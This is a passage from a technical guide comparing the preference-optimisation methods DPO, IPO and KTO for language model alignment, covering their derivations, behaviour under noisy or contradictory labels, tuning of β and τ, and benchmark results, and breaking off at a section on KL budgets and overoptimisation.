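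Which of these approaches works better may depend on label quality. Difficult pairs are the most informative if their labels are right, but mislabelled pairs are also difficult for a model that has learned the true preference. Selecting pairs with large margins is safer when labels are unreliable, but it repeats what the model has already learned. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) provides PrefCleanBench, a benchmark that compares 13 cleaning methods across datasets, models and training algorithms.

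### Checks to run before training

Most of these problems leave traces that one can look for in a few hundred pairs:

- Count empty responses, repeated prompts and pairs whose responses give the same final answer.
- Have one judge score the preferred responses, the rejected responses and the starting model's own answers to the same prompts. If the preferred responses are clearly worse than the model's own, expect smaller gains. If the two responses in most pairs score about the same, expect little useful signal.
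- Have a second, independent judge relabel 400 pairs. If both judges err at random on 10% of clear-cut pairs, they will agree on 82% of them, and at 20% they will agree on 68%. The standard error is about 2 points. Close calls also lower agreement, and biases that both judges share raise it, so this gives only a rough estimate of the flip rate.
- Measure how often the longer response wins, especially among pairs with similar quality scores. Then train briefly and compare the length of new answers with those of the starting model, because the stored pairs can hide the bias.
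- Compute the distance between the average embeddings of preferred and rejected responses, using the model that will be trained. Im and Li suggest this as a sign of how sensitive training will be to noise. There is no universal threshold, so it is most useful for comparing datasets or starting models.
- Compare any filter with a random subset of the same size, on prompts that the filter never touched.

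## Using IPO when preferences are nearly unanimous

Correct labels can still make preferences look more certain than they are. If response A beats response B in every comparison in the data, the Bradley-Terry model can match this only with an infinite score gap, so DPO's ideal policy assigns B zero probability for any β. At β = 0.1, a 90% win rate requires a log-ratio gap of 22, 99% requires 46 and 99.9% requires 69, so the limit on drift from the reference model weakens as preferences become more certain. Azar and colleagues designed IPO to prevent this.

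### How often preferences look unanimous

Most preference datasets have one label per pair, and a single label always looks unanimous. If 80% of judges prefer A to B, one label still makes it look as if everyone prefers the same response. Extra labels reveal the disagreement only gradually. Three judges would all agree on this pair 52% of the time, five judges 33% and ten judges 11%. *ROPO* cites studies that put the noise in preference labels at 20–40%, so many apparently certain preferences are wrong or disputed.

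Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that when no response appears in more than one pair and each response has its own free parameter, the DPO loss approaches its minimum only as the gap in every pair goes to infinity. This holds for every β, which changes only how fast training approaches that limit. Language models share parameters between responses, but Fisch and colleagues argue that a model with billions of parameters trained on one label per pair comes close to this case.

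In practice, training stops long before the gap becomes infinite. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, show that the gap for a single pair trained in isolation grows roughly as log(training time)/β. At β = 0.1, each increase of 10 in the gap multiplies the total training time needed by about 2.7. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that early stopping and similar constraints explain why DPO often works despite its degenerate optimum. But the amount of drift then depends on when training stops as well as on β.

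### How a reward model limits the damage

Two-stage training has the same problem in theory, since the best-fitting reward gap is also infinite. Azar and colleagues argue that it is more robust in practice because the reward model never fits the labels perfectly and regularisation keeps its scores finite.

Suppose the reward model scores A only 3 points above B. If the reference model produces A and B equally often, the target policy for reinforcement learning produces A 95% of the time at β = 1 and 57% at β = 10, so β again controls drift from the reference model. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it can't get this regularisation from underfitting one.

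Fisch and colleagues restore this protection without reinforcement learning. They train a reward model on the pairs, then fit the policy so that its implicit reward margin matches the reward model's score difference. They report that this performs about as well as earlier direct preference methods on unbiased preference data, and significantly better than DPO and IPO on biased data.

### Deriving the IPO loss

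Azar and colleagues start from a general objective:

```
maximise   average of Ψ( P(y beats y′) )  −  τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)
```

Here y comes from the policy, y′ comes from the distribution μ that supplied the compared responses, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, averaging Ψ of the preference probability over y′ gives r(y) minus a constant, so the objective is the same one that RLHF and DPO optimise.

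Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a win rate from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the objective, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31. At 100% the log-odds are infinite, and no finite KL penalty can balance them.

IPO sets Ψ(q) = q, the identity function, so the objective rewards the win rate itself, which can't exceed 1. Its optimal policy, given earlier, depends on each response's average win rate against μ, written w(y) here. Under that policy, the log-ratio gap h between any two responses satisfies

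```
h(y,y′)  =  log[ π(y)/π_ref(y) ] − log[ π(y′)/π_ref(y′) ]  =  [ w(y) − w(y′) ] / τ
```

One could train the policy by minimising the squared difference between the two sides, but w is unknown. Azar and colleagues show that a single label, 1 if y won and 0 if it lost, can replace w(y) − w(y′). The label may not equal the difference in average win rates for a given pair, but the two average losses differ only by a constant if y and y′ are drawn independently from μ, because h is a term for y minus the same term for y′.

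Each stored pair counts twice, once in each order. With h now measured from the preferred response to the dispreferred one, the two terms combine:

```
½ (h − 1/τ)²  +  ½ h²   =   ( h − 1/(2τ) )²  +  constant
```

This is the IPO loss. Its target of 1/(2τ) is halfway between the targets for the two orders, 1/τ and 0.

The IPO derivation fails if the responses are not independent, for example when a developer pairs the best of several candidates with the worst. The loss still moves every gap towards 1/(2τ), but the result may no longer maximise the average win rate minus the KL penalty. Even with independent draws, the optimum depends on the sampling distribution μ. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) includes this dependence in its analysis.

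### Two and three responses

Suppose the reference model and μ both give each of two responses a probability of 50%, and the first response always beats the second. If comparing a response with itself counts as a 50% win, the average win rates are 75% and 25%. IPO then gives the winner a probability of σ(0.5/τ), while DPO's ideal policy gives it 100% at every setting.

Azar and colleagues also trained policies over three responses, A, B and C, starting from equal probabilities. The first dataset contains one comparison of each pair: A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. They ran 18,000 training steps with 10 random seeds for each setting. DPO always converged to producing only A, however large τ was. IPO stayed closer to the reference model as τ increased. The table shows the exact minimum of the IPO loss for both examples.

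| τ | Two responses: winner's probability | Three responses: probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 34%, 33%, 32% |
| 1 | 62% | 45%, 32%, 23% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 96%, 3%, 0.1% |

In their next experiment, they report that DPO reduced the probability of a response that never wins to zero at every τ, whereas IPO's reduction depended on τ. The paper describes the dataset as one win for A over B and one for B over A. That dataset can't produce this result, because the two labels cancel and both methods would stay at the reference model. The reported results do fit a dataset in which A and C each beat B once. IPO would then give B a probability of 32% at τ = 10, 23% at τ = 1 and 0.3% at τ = 0.1.

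These experiments confirm that the losses behave as the theory predicts, but they are very different from normal language model training. Each response had its own parameter, and with batches of nine, the first experiment used each of its three comparisons about 54,000 times. Language model training usually uses each pair only a few times. Azar and colleagues left tests on language models to future work.

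### What the fixed target does to weak and strong preferences

With many labels for a pair, IPO does distinguish weak preferences from strong ones. If a response wins a share p of the comparisons, the best gap for that pair alone is (2p − 1)/(2τ):

| Observed win rate | Best gap for DPO, β = 0.1 | Best gap for IPO, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
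| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 |

With one label per pair, every pair falls in the last row. A preference that 51% of judges share gets the same target as one that 99% share. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, points out that the target corresponds to an implicit reward margin of ½, whatever the true margin. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a margin of ½ means that 62% of judges prefer the response, so IPO overstates preferences weaker than that and understates stronger ones.

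This criticism matters most if the model memorises each pair. If it instead treats similar pairs alike, their labels average out, and a kind of response that wins 80% of its comparisons gets a gap near 3 instead of 5. IPO's derivation relies on this averaging. A large model trained for many passes over a small dataset may average very little, and DPO's gaps also grow most under these conditions.

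IPO also penalises gaps above the target. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so a gap of 10 has the same loss as a gap of 0, and training lowers the first as strongly as it raises the second. Lowering the gap is reasonable if the model has overfitted a pair of nearly equal responses. But if the rejected response is plainly wrong, the update weakens a preference the model has learned correctly.

IPO handles wrong labels less well than some descriptions suggest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes its robustness to the bounded influence of mislabelled pairs. A flipped label has a finite target, but its pull grows with the distance from that target. If the model correctly favours the better response by a gap of 5, a flipped label at τ = 0.1 pulls twice as hard as it would have before training. Under DPO at β = 0.1, the flipped label's pull rises by only about a quarter and can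 never more than double.

Several later methods set a separate margin for each pair. ODPO, as described in *AMaPO* (2025), bases it on the difference between two scores from an external reward model. Rho's MADPO also trains a reward model, then gives more weight to pairs with small reward differences than to pairs with large ones. Both methods can distinguish weak preferences from strong ones, but they need the reward model that DPO and IPO were meant to avoid.

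### The "New Desiderata" critique

Hu and colleagues examine how the ideal policy changes as regularisation goes from very strong to very weak. Their results partly favour IPO because, with one label per pair, DPO's ideal policy does not depend on the reference model at any β, while IPO's moves smoothly away from the reference model as τ falls.

Hu and colleagues object that, as τ approaches zero, IPO's ideal policy produces only the response with the highest average win rate. They would prefer a policy that reproduces the preference distribution, in which a response that is twice as likely to beat another as to lose to it also appears twice as often. They tested three responses whose probabilities under this distribution are 60%, 30% and 10%. With almost no regularisation, DPO and IPO both converged to always producing the first response. Hu and colleagues' own loss, TYPO, came close to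 the intended proportions. They also prove that no loss in a broad family that includes DPO and IPO can move the policy from the reference model to this distribution as regularisation weakens.

They also prove that a loss in this family can't improve responses to prompts the reference model handles badly without disturbing responses to prompts it handles well, because the loss applies the same regularisation to both. Suppose the reference model writes three responses with the ideal probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With accurate win rates and a regularisation setting of 1, the optimal policy would change these to 78%, 20% and 2% under DPO, and to 65%, 28% and 7% under IPO.

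These changes make the most preferred response more common, which is what both objectives reward. They are a drawback when the user wants varied answers or a model that reflects how opinion is divided. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the value of their criterion depends on the application.

### Results on language models

Xu and colleagues provide the most direct test of IPO's mechanism. They trained seven models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to prefer correct solutions to maths problems over incorrect ones, with β and τ both at 0.1. DPO's average gaps reached 204 to 1,540, while IPO's ended between 0.5 and 7.2, against a target of 5. IPO's gap also varied much less across four random seeds, from 4.9 to 7.1, compared with 152 to 2,219 for DPO.

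A small gap doesn't always mean that the model has reached its target. On a larger set of 11,600 maths problems, IPO's gap was only 0.4, compared with 465 for DPO. IPO kept the gap bounded, but such a small gap also suggests that the model had learned very little about the preferences.

Limiting the gaps did not produce better models. Xu and colleagues trained three newer models on UltraFeedback and measured how well they followed instructions (IFEval) and how often they ranked preference pairs correctly. The table gives the DPO and IPO results as percentages averaged over five seeds.

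| Model | IFEval: imitation training only | IFEval: DPO | IFEval: IPO | Pairs ranked correctly: DPO | Pairs ranked correctly: IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 63.1 | 65.1 | 64.2 | 45.4 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.8 | 60.6 | 59.7 | 47.0 | 42.8 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 70.3 | 71.9 | 70.3 | 55.2 | 45.2 |

IPO scored lower than DPO in every comparison, although some of the IFEval differences are about as large as the variation between seeds. Xu and colleagues used default settings for the baselines, so the results reflect the choice of τ = 0.1 as much as IPO itself. A smaller τ would have allowed the model to change more.

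Rho did tune this setting, trying 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for each method on Reddit summaries with Qwen2.5-7B. When a judge model compared the summaries, MADPO's net win rate (the share of wins minus the share of losses) was 65 to 68 points against IPO and 31 to 35 points against DPO. This suggests that IPO did much worse than DPO, though Rho doesn't report a direct comparison. The test covers one task and one base model, and Rho was testing his own new method.

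*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025), the broadest tuned comparison, found smaller differences. Each of its main tests on Llama 3 models covered at least six values of β and four learning rates. After tuning, every method performed about as well as DPO or worse. The choice that mattered most was whether a loss compares the two responses in a pair, as DPO and IPO do, or scores each one independently.

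IPO did beat DPO in the MMLU-Pro tests of Llama 3.1 8B by Gopalan and colleagues, described earlier.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found overoptimisation in IPO runs as well as DPO runs. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) states that IPO resolves the problem because bounded preferences can't overwhelm the KL penalty, which is true of the ideal objective. However, *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO's loss, like DPO's, constrains only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities.

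### Choosing IPO and setting τ

DPO with early stopping is the better default, since tuned comparisons show no general advantage for IPO. IPO is most useful when one response in each pair nearly always wins and training makes many passes over a small dataset, especially without a reliable held-out test to show when to stop DPO. If preference strength varies widely and a good reward model is available, a method that sets a separate margin for each pair suits the data better.

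When a pair has several labels, it is better to keep each one as a separate training example. Replacing an 80% preference with a majority vote raises IPO's optimal gap at τ = 0.1 from 3 to 5, and DPO's from a finite value to infinity.

One can set τ by deciding how much change in relative probability is acceptable for a single pair. A target gap of 2 (τ = 0.25) multiplies the preferred response's probability relative to the other's by about 7, and a gap of 5 (τ = 0.1) multiplies it by about 150. Using the same number for τ and β makes IPO much more conservative than DPO. For win rates near 50%, the two methods aim for similar gaps when τ is a quarter of β, so τ = 0.025 is a fairer match for DPO at β = 0.1.

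Xu and colleagues measured how closely the gap followed its target over 1,000 training steps:

| τ | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target gap | 50 | 25 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Measured gap | 45.9 | 26.2 | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.9 |

The measured gap was close to its target at small τ but nearly twice the target at τ = 0.2. A sweep over this range should therefore record both the final gap and the quality of new responses. If the gap is far below its target, the learning rate or the length of training is probably the limit, and changing τ may not help. If the gap is near its target but the responses have hardly improved, a smaller τ is worth trying.

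A value may mean something different in another project's code, so it helps to check the code before copying it. Targets differ, as described earlier, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* also uses β for 1/τ, so a larger β there weakens the penalty. Gorbatovski and colleagues note that training code often divides log-probabilities by response length. For two 200-token responses, a target of 5 per token would mean a total gap of 1,000.

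## Using KTO when feedback is unpaired, noisy or contradictory

DPO and IPO need two responses to the same prompt, but real users usually give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to the one answer they received. Similarly, a test result shows only whether a single program passed or failed. KTO trains on single judgements like these, and people have extended it beyond chat. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on it to train models on the results of running code. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies it to diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token at a time.

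### From prospect theory to a loss function

The method takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge uncertain gains and losses. People compare each outcome with a reference point, and a loss hurts them more than an equal gain pleases them. From experiments with monetary gambles, Tversky and Kahneman estimated how much value a typical person attaches to an outcome z, given a reference point z0:

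```
value =  (z − z0)^0.88            for gains
value = −2.25 · (z0 − z)^0.88     for losses
```

By this formula, losing $100 weighs as much as gaining about $250.

Ethayarajh and colleagues apply the same idea to language models. The outcome becomes a response's log-ratio, r = log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). They replace the power function, which is numerically unstable in training, with the logistic function σ:

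```
value of a desirable response    =  λ_D · σ( β · (r − z0) )
value of an undesirable response =  λ_U · σ( β · (z0 − r) )

L_KTO = average of ( λ − value ),   where λ is λ_D or λ_U to match the label
```

The loss falls when the log-ratio of a desirable response rises above the reference point or that of an undesirable response falls below it. For both kinds of response, the loss flattens at the extremes, and a larger β makes it flatten sooner. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable and undesirable examples count, respectively.

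DPO fits the same framework. Its value function is log σ, and its reference point is the implicit reward of the other response in the pair. KTO instead uses the average log-ratio over the policy's possible outputs, which is the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, so it doesn't need paired responses.

Ethayarajh and colleagues say that people almost certainly value text differently from gambles. This limits the analogy with human psychology, so the case for KTO depends on how well the method works.

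### Estimating the reference point

Computing z0 properly would mean sampling from the policy at every step, which is slow. KTO instead reuses the responses in the current batch. It matches each prompt with the response that belongs to the next prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. The correctly matched responses would give a poor estimate because people often chose them as especially good or bad examples. If four mismatched pairs have log-ratios of +1, −2, +4 and +1, then z0 is 1. The estimate is biased, and it needs at least two examples per batch.

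In the earlier worked pair, training moved the log-ratios to +2 for the preferred response and −3 for the rejected one. With β = 0.1, z0 = 1 and both weights at 1, the KTO losses are now 0.475 and 0.401, down from 0.5 each at the start.

Ethayarajh and colleagues explain that the reference point z0 forces the model to learn what makes a response good, because crudely raising a desirable response's probability also raises the KL divergence and the loss doesn't improve. But KTO treats z0 as a constant when it computes the gradient. z0 therefore changes how much each example affects the update, but no part of the update directly opposes a rise in KL divergence.

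*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* recommends setting z0 to zero only when the model has already learned to imitate the same desirable responses that KTO will train on, because the estimate of z0 then soon approaches zero anyway.

### Setting the two weights

Real feedback is often lopsided. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends KTO for such data and gives the example of 90% good and 10% bad responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that it is generally best to choose weights for which

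```
1  ≤  (λ_D · number of desirable examples) / (λ_U · number of undesirable examples)  ≤  1.5
```

With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, λ_U = 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15 satisfy the rule. With nine thumbs-up for every thumbs-down, λ_D = 1 and λ_U between 6 and 9 satisfy it. "KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" suggests setting the rule's ratio below 1 when avoiding bad outputs matters more than producing good ones, as in toxicity prevention.

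The rule affects when KTO raises the probability of a response that has received both kinds of label. If a share q of its labels are desirable, the labels push its probability up on average when q·λ_D exceeds (1 − q)·λ_U. At a ratio of exactly 1, the break-even value of q equals the share of desirable labels in the whole dataset. In the thumbs-up example, KTO would push down a kind of response that 85% of users liked, because 90% of all labels are desirable.

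Large weights also magnify labelling errors. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 good responses and 10,000 bad ones, and 5% of the labels in each group are wrong. The desirable class then contains 950 good responses and 500 bad ones, and under the rule each of these counts roughly 6.6 to 9.9 times as much as a response in the undesirable class.

### The 2024 experiments

Ethayarajh and colleagues first compared KTO with DPO on Pythia models of 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and first-generation Llama models of 7, 13 and 30 billion. They trained the models on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless set and two other collections, splitting each preference pair into one desirable and one undesirable example. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with the target answers for imitation training.

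After imitation training, KTO was competitive with DPO at every model size. Without it, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, and the two methods did not differ significantly on Pythia. DPO without imitation training produced long, rambling answers that sometimes invented further turns of the conversation. All methods used DPO's default learning rate. The researchers later found that KTO usually works best at 2 to 10 times that rate, so these results may understate KTO's performance.

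The best-known KTO results come from training Zephyr-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, for one pass over UltraFeedback. The benchmarks include GSM8K for school maths, BIG-Bench Hard for reasoning, and TyDi QA for question answering in several languages.

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | TyDi QA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
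| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| KTO with z0 = 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO with DPO's value function, log σ | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |

KTO's 13.5-point lead on GSM8K is large but uncertain. Every GSM8K score in this set is a multiple of 0.5, which is consistent with a test of 200 questions. With that many questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 points. The lead also depends on KTO's settings. Raising λ_D from 1 to 2 cut its GSM8K score to 43.0, and raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut it to 45.0.

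KTO might have benefited from data that had started out as pairs. To check this, the researchers kept only one response per prompt, which halved the data, and KTO still beat DPO on all four tests in the table. They repeated the check with Mistral 7B on OpenAssistant, where the two responses to a prompt were written independently. With GPT-4 as the judge, KTO won 65.2% of comparisons using all responses and 63.1% using one per prompt, while DPO won 60.0%. The 90% intervals, about 4 points either side, overlap. Human judges saw a clearer difference, with win rates of 72.9% for KTO on the full data and 62.1% for DPO over 214 comparisons each.

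A third check discarded 90% of the desirable examples before training Llama 7B and raised λ_D to 13.33. KTO still matched or exceeded DPO trained on the full data.

This tolerance doesn't extend to every imbalance. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, discarded 99% of the desirable responses in the Helpful and Harmless data and trained Pythia 6.9B on the rest with KTO. The win rate was only 22.6%, and the model produced many repeated and meaningless tokens. Raising β tenfold and a hundredfold didn't fix this. Undesirable labels mark responses to avoid, but even thousands of them don't specify what to write. When they discarded 99% of the undesirable responses instead, the win rate was 48.3%.

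KTO can train on desirable examples alone, but there is little reason to do so. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that with a small β the results were similar to those of ordinary imitation training.

Splitting pairs also assumes that the preferred response is desirable, when it may only be the better of two bad answers. Real thumbs-up data doesn't need this assumption. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this way of converting pairs naive and expect a more careful one to work better. If a judge has scored the responses, one can label those above a threshold desirable.

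### Why KTO tolerates noise and why it underfits

KTO weights the update for a single example by λ·β·σ(s)·(1 − σ(s)), where the scaled reward s is β(r − z0) for a desirable response and −β(r − z0) for an undesirable one. A negative s therefore always means that the policy conflicts with the label. The table compares this weight with DPO's at the same margin, leaving out the factors λ and β.

| Scaled reward (KTO) or margin (DPO) | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
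|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO weight | 0.0025 | 0.045 | 0.25 | 0.045 | 0.0025 |
| DPO weight | 0.998 | 0.953 | 0.5 | 0.047 | 0.0025 |

DPO and KTO both stop updating the policy on examples that it already gets right. On examples that it gets badly wrong, DPO still makes nearly full-strength updates, while KTO makes almost none.

At the start of training, every log-ratio is zero, so every example has the full weight of 0.25 and KTO filters nothing. If someone has labelled a rude answer desirable, training on many correctly labelled rude answers makes rudeness less probable in general. The mislabelled answer's log-ratio falls as well, and its influence fades. At β = 0.1, a scaled reward of −6 puts the log-ratio 60 below the reference point.

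The shape of the loss protects against random errors in another way. A flipped label turns a loss of ℓ into 1 − ℓ when both weights are 1. If labels flip with probability ε, the average loss is

```
(1 − ε) · ℓ  +  ε · (1 − ℓ)   =   (1 − 2ε) · ℓ  +  ε
```

With z0 held fixed, this has the same minimum as the clean loss for any ε below 50%. Flipping 20% of labels shrinks the average update to 60% of its size but doesn't change its direction. Flips do shrink DPO's best margin, and the corrected DPO losses need an estimate of ε to undo this, which KTO doesn't need. The calculation covers only random flips, so KTO can still learn a bias such as a preference for length.

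The same flatness can make KTO underfit. If most short answers in a dataset are bad but a few are exactly right, early training pushes down the good ones along with the bad. By the time the good answers' scaled reward reaches −6, the labels that could correct the mistake have 1% of their original weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that KTO could ignore data that is hard to learn but necessary, and so underfit complex distributions. They advise a lower β and more training epochs.

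Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 turns a scaled reward of −6 into −0.6 and raises the weight from 0.0025 to 0.23. The update is also multiplied by β, which is now ten times smaller, so it becomes about nine times as strong overall. But mislabelled examples regain influence too, because the loss does not distinguish them from hard ones. A lower β also lets the policy drift further from the reference model.

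The last row of the Zephyr results is some evidence that the flat region matters. Replacing KTO's value function with log σ restored the strong push on badly wrong examples and removed most of KTO's advantage over DPO on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute KTO's results partly to noise in public preference data, but they didn't test this by flipping labels. They expect DPO to work better on preference data with little noise and few contradictions.

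### When judges contradict each other

Suppose 60% of judges prefer response A and 40% prefer B, while the reference model produces A 20% of the time and B 80%. DPO's ideal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A by (0.6/0.4)^(1/β). At β = 1 the odds become 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, so the policy produces A only about 27% of the time, even though most judges prefer it.

For KTO, each comparison becomes one desirable and one undesirable label, so 60% of A's labels are desirable. With equal weights of 1, the average loss on A is

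```
0.6 · (1 − σ(s))  +  0.4 · σ(s)   =   0.6 − 0.2 · σ(s)
```

This keeps falling as s rises, and the loss on B keeps falling as B becomes less likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that the optimal KTO policy always produces A. Their proof treats z0 as fixed, as the training updates do. If z0 were the exact KL divergence, the loss in this example would be lowest when A's probability is about 88%, but each update would still raise that probability.

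The table shows how often each method's ideal policy writes A as the regularisation setting changes.

| β (τ for IPO) | DPO | IPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 22% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 23% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 40% | 100% |

A defender of DPO can reply that 27% is the intended result. A β of 1 strongly penalises drift from the reference model, and a 60% majority is weak evidence, so the policy moves only a little. Anyone who wants more of A can lower β. Lowering β doesn't change KTO's ideal policy, which ignores both β and the reference model whenever there is a majority. DPO's ideal policy ignores them only when the labels are unanimous. In practice, KTO's updates shrink and training ends, which limits how far the policy moves.

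This reply is convincing for two short responses, but less so for long ones. As described earlier, a difference in length alone can make one response so much more likely under the reference model that DPO would reverse the ranking only if a very large majority preferred the other. KTO's ranking doesn't depend on this starting point, which could be an advantage for long responses.

Whether the majority should always win depends on why the judges disagree. If the 40% made mistakes, KTO recovers the right answer. If they are a group with different needs, KTO's ideal policy never gives them the response they prefer, even if the majority is only 51%. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with many theories of fairness, such as John Rawls's, and that wide use of such models could make people's preferences more alike. Which kind of disagreement a dataset contains can't be determined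 from the labels alone.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also present the theorem as evidence that KTO handles intransitive preferences better. However, the theorem covers only two responses, which can't form a cycle. In the earlier cycle of three responses with 80% win rates, each response would receive equal numbers of desirable and undesirable labels. The average KTO loss would then be 0.5 at every value of s, so training on these labels would neither favour a response nor correct the policy if it drifted.

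### Comparing DPO, IPO and KTO under equal conditions

The tuned comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues, introduced earlier, includes DPO and IPO but not KTO. The method closest to KTO in that comparison is APO-Zero, whose loss is the same as KTO's when z0 = 0 and the weights are equal. The table shows win rates for the first two tests and average accuracy on six maths benchmarks for the others, all in percent.

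| Test | DPO | IPO | APO-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | 91.2 | 91.4 | 92.6 |
| ArenaHard (difficult chat prompts), Llama 3.1 8B | 19.0 | 19.1 | 17.3 |
| Maths, Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.2 | 30.0 | 28.4 |
| Maths, Qwen 2.5 14B | 32.8 | 32.3 | 30.8 |

DPO and IPO perform nearly equally throughout. APO-Zero matches them on the easy summarisation task but does slightly worse on the others. Gorbatovski and colleagues likewise found that losses that compare the two responses in a pair perform better. Across the eight losses they tested, this advantage appeared on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter chat models and in maths at 14 billion, with little difference at 3 billion.

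The suggested cause is that the losses respond differently when the implicit rewards of both responses to a prompt rise by the same amount. This shift leaves the DPO loss unchanged but changes a loss that scores the responses separately. A model trained with separate scoring may therefore use some of its capacity on such shifts and have less left for difficult pairs. Experiments with small synthetic networks support this explanation, but it remains a hypothesis.

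APO-Zero is an imperfect substitute for KTO. The chat models were first trained on UltraChat, a different dataset from the preference data, and Ethayarajh and colleagues say that KTO needs a proper estimate of z0 in such cases. In their ablation, setting z0 to zero lowered the GSM8K score by 4.0 points.

Guo and colleagues did test KTO itself, as a baseline for their own method. They trained a Mistral 7B model on UltraFeedback at a range of β values and kept each method's best result on each benchmark:

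| | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | IFEval | ARC | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.4 | 5.52 | 19.2 | 61.8 | 43.5 |
| KTO | 17.4 | 5.98 | 25.7 | 55.4 | 41.0 |

KTO was better at following precise instructions (IFEval) and at multi-turn conversation (MT-Bench), while DPO was better at science questions (ARC) and at avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). On Pythia 6.9B with the Helpful and Harmless data, KTO clearly beat DPO across the sweep. However, KTO still overoptimised at β = 0.1, where its answers grew from 113.6 to 235.6 tokens during training while the win rate fell by 6.6%.

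Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models with all three methods. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at GSM8K training problems. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K test problems each model solved.

| Model size | Before training | DPO | IPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.6 | 34.0 | 34.5 | 33.8 |
| 1.5B | 31.2 | 49.1 | 52.2 | 51.2 |
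| 7B | 75.8 | 83.9 | 81.4 | 80.2 |

DPO ranked last at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion. In a larger set of runs at 1.5 billion, with five random seeds per method, neither IPO nor KTO differed significantly from DPO. The differences between methods nearly vanished outside the training task. On the harder MATH benchmark, DPO scored 26.5% and KTO 26.6%.

Li used β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for every method, which does not guarantee that each was equally well tuned. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend five times that learning rate for KTO, and β = 0.1 restrains IPO much more than DPO. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' searches, the best β for chat training on Llama 3.1 8B was 0.003 for DPO and 0.001 for IPO. KTO's last place at 7 billion parameters could easily be due to its settings.

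None of these comparisons tunes all three methods equally or consistently favours one method. For paired data, they give little reason to replace DPO unless the labels are very noisy, in which case KTO is worth trying with its own learning rate. Of the three, only KTO applies directly to thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. DPO and IPO would require generating a second response to each prompt and having someone compare the two.

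## Setting the KL budget and the stopping point

With DPO, IPO or KTO, one has to decide how far the policy may move from the reference model and when to stop training. The model learns hardly anything from the preferences if it moves too little, but it overoptimises and its responses get worse if it moves too far. The KL budget is the KL divergence that one allows a run, or that the run ends up using.

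### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

In RLHF, overoptimisation occurs when reinforcement learning finds responses that the reward model, an imperfect substitute for human judgement, scores too highly. DPO can also overoptimise, even though it has no separate reward model and samples no responses during training.

But the implicit reward is still a reward model fitted to a limited set of pairs, and the policy is always the optimal policy for it. An error in a response's implicit reward therefore changes how often the model writes that response. Suppose a bad response appears in none of the pairs, and training makes its implicit reward 0.5 too high. At β = 0.1, its log-ratio is then 5 too high, so the policy writes it about 150 times as often as it should, relative to other responses.

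Loss on held-out pairs rises with ordinary overfitting, but it may not rise with overoptimisation. The pairs contain stored responses, and a policy can rank those correctly while writing something quite different.

### The Pythia experiments

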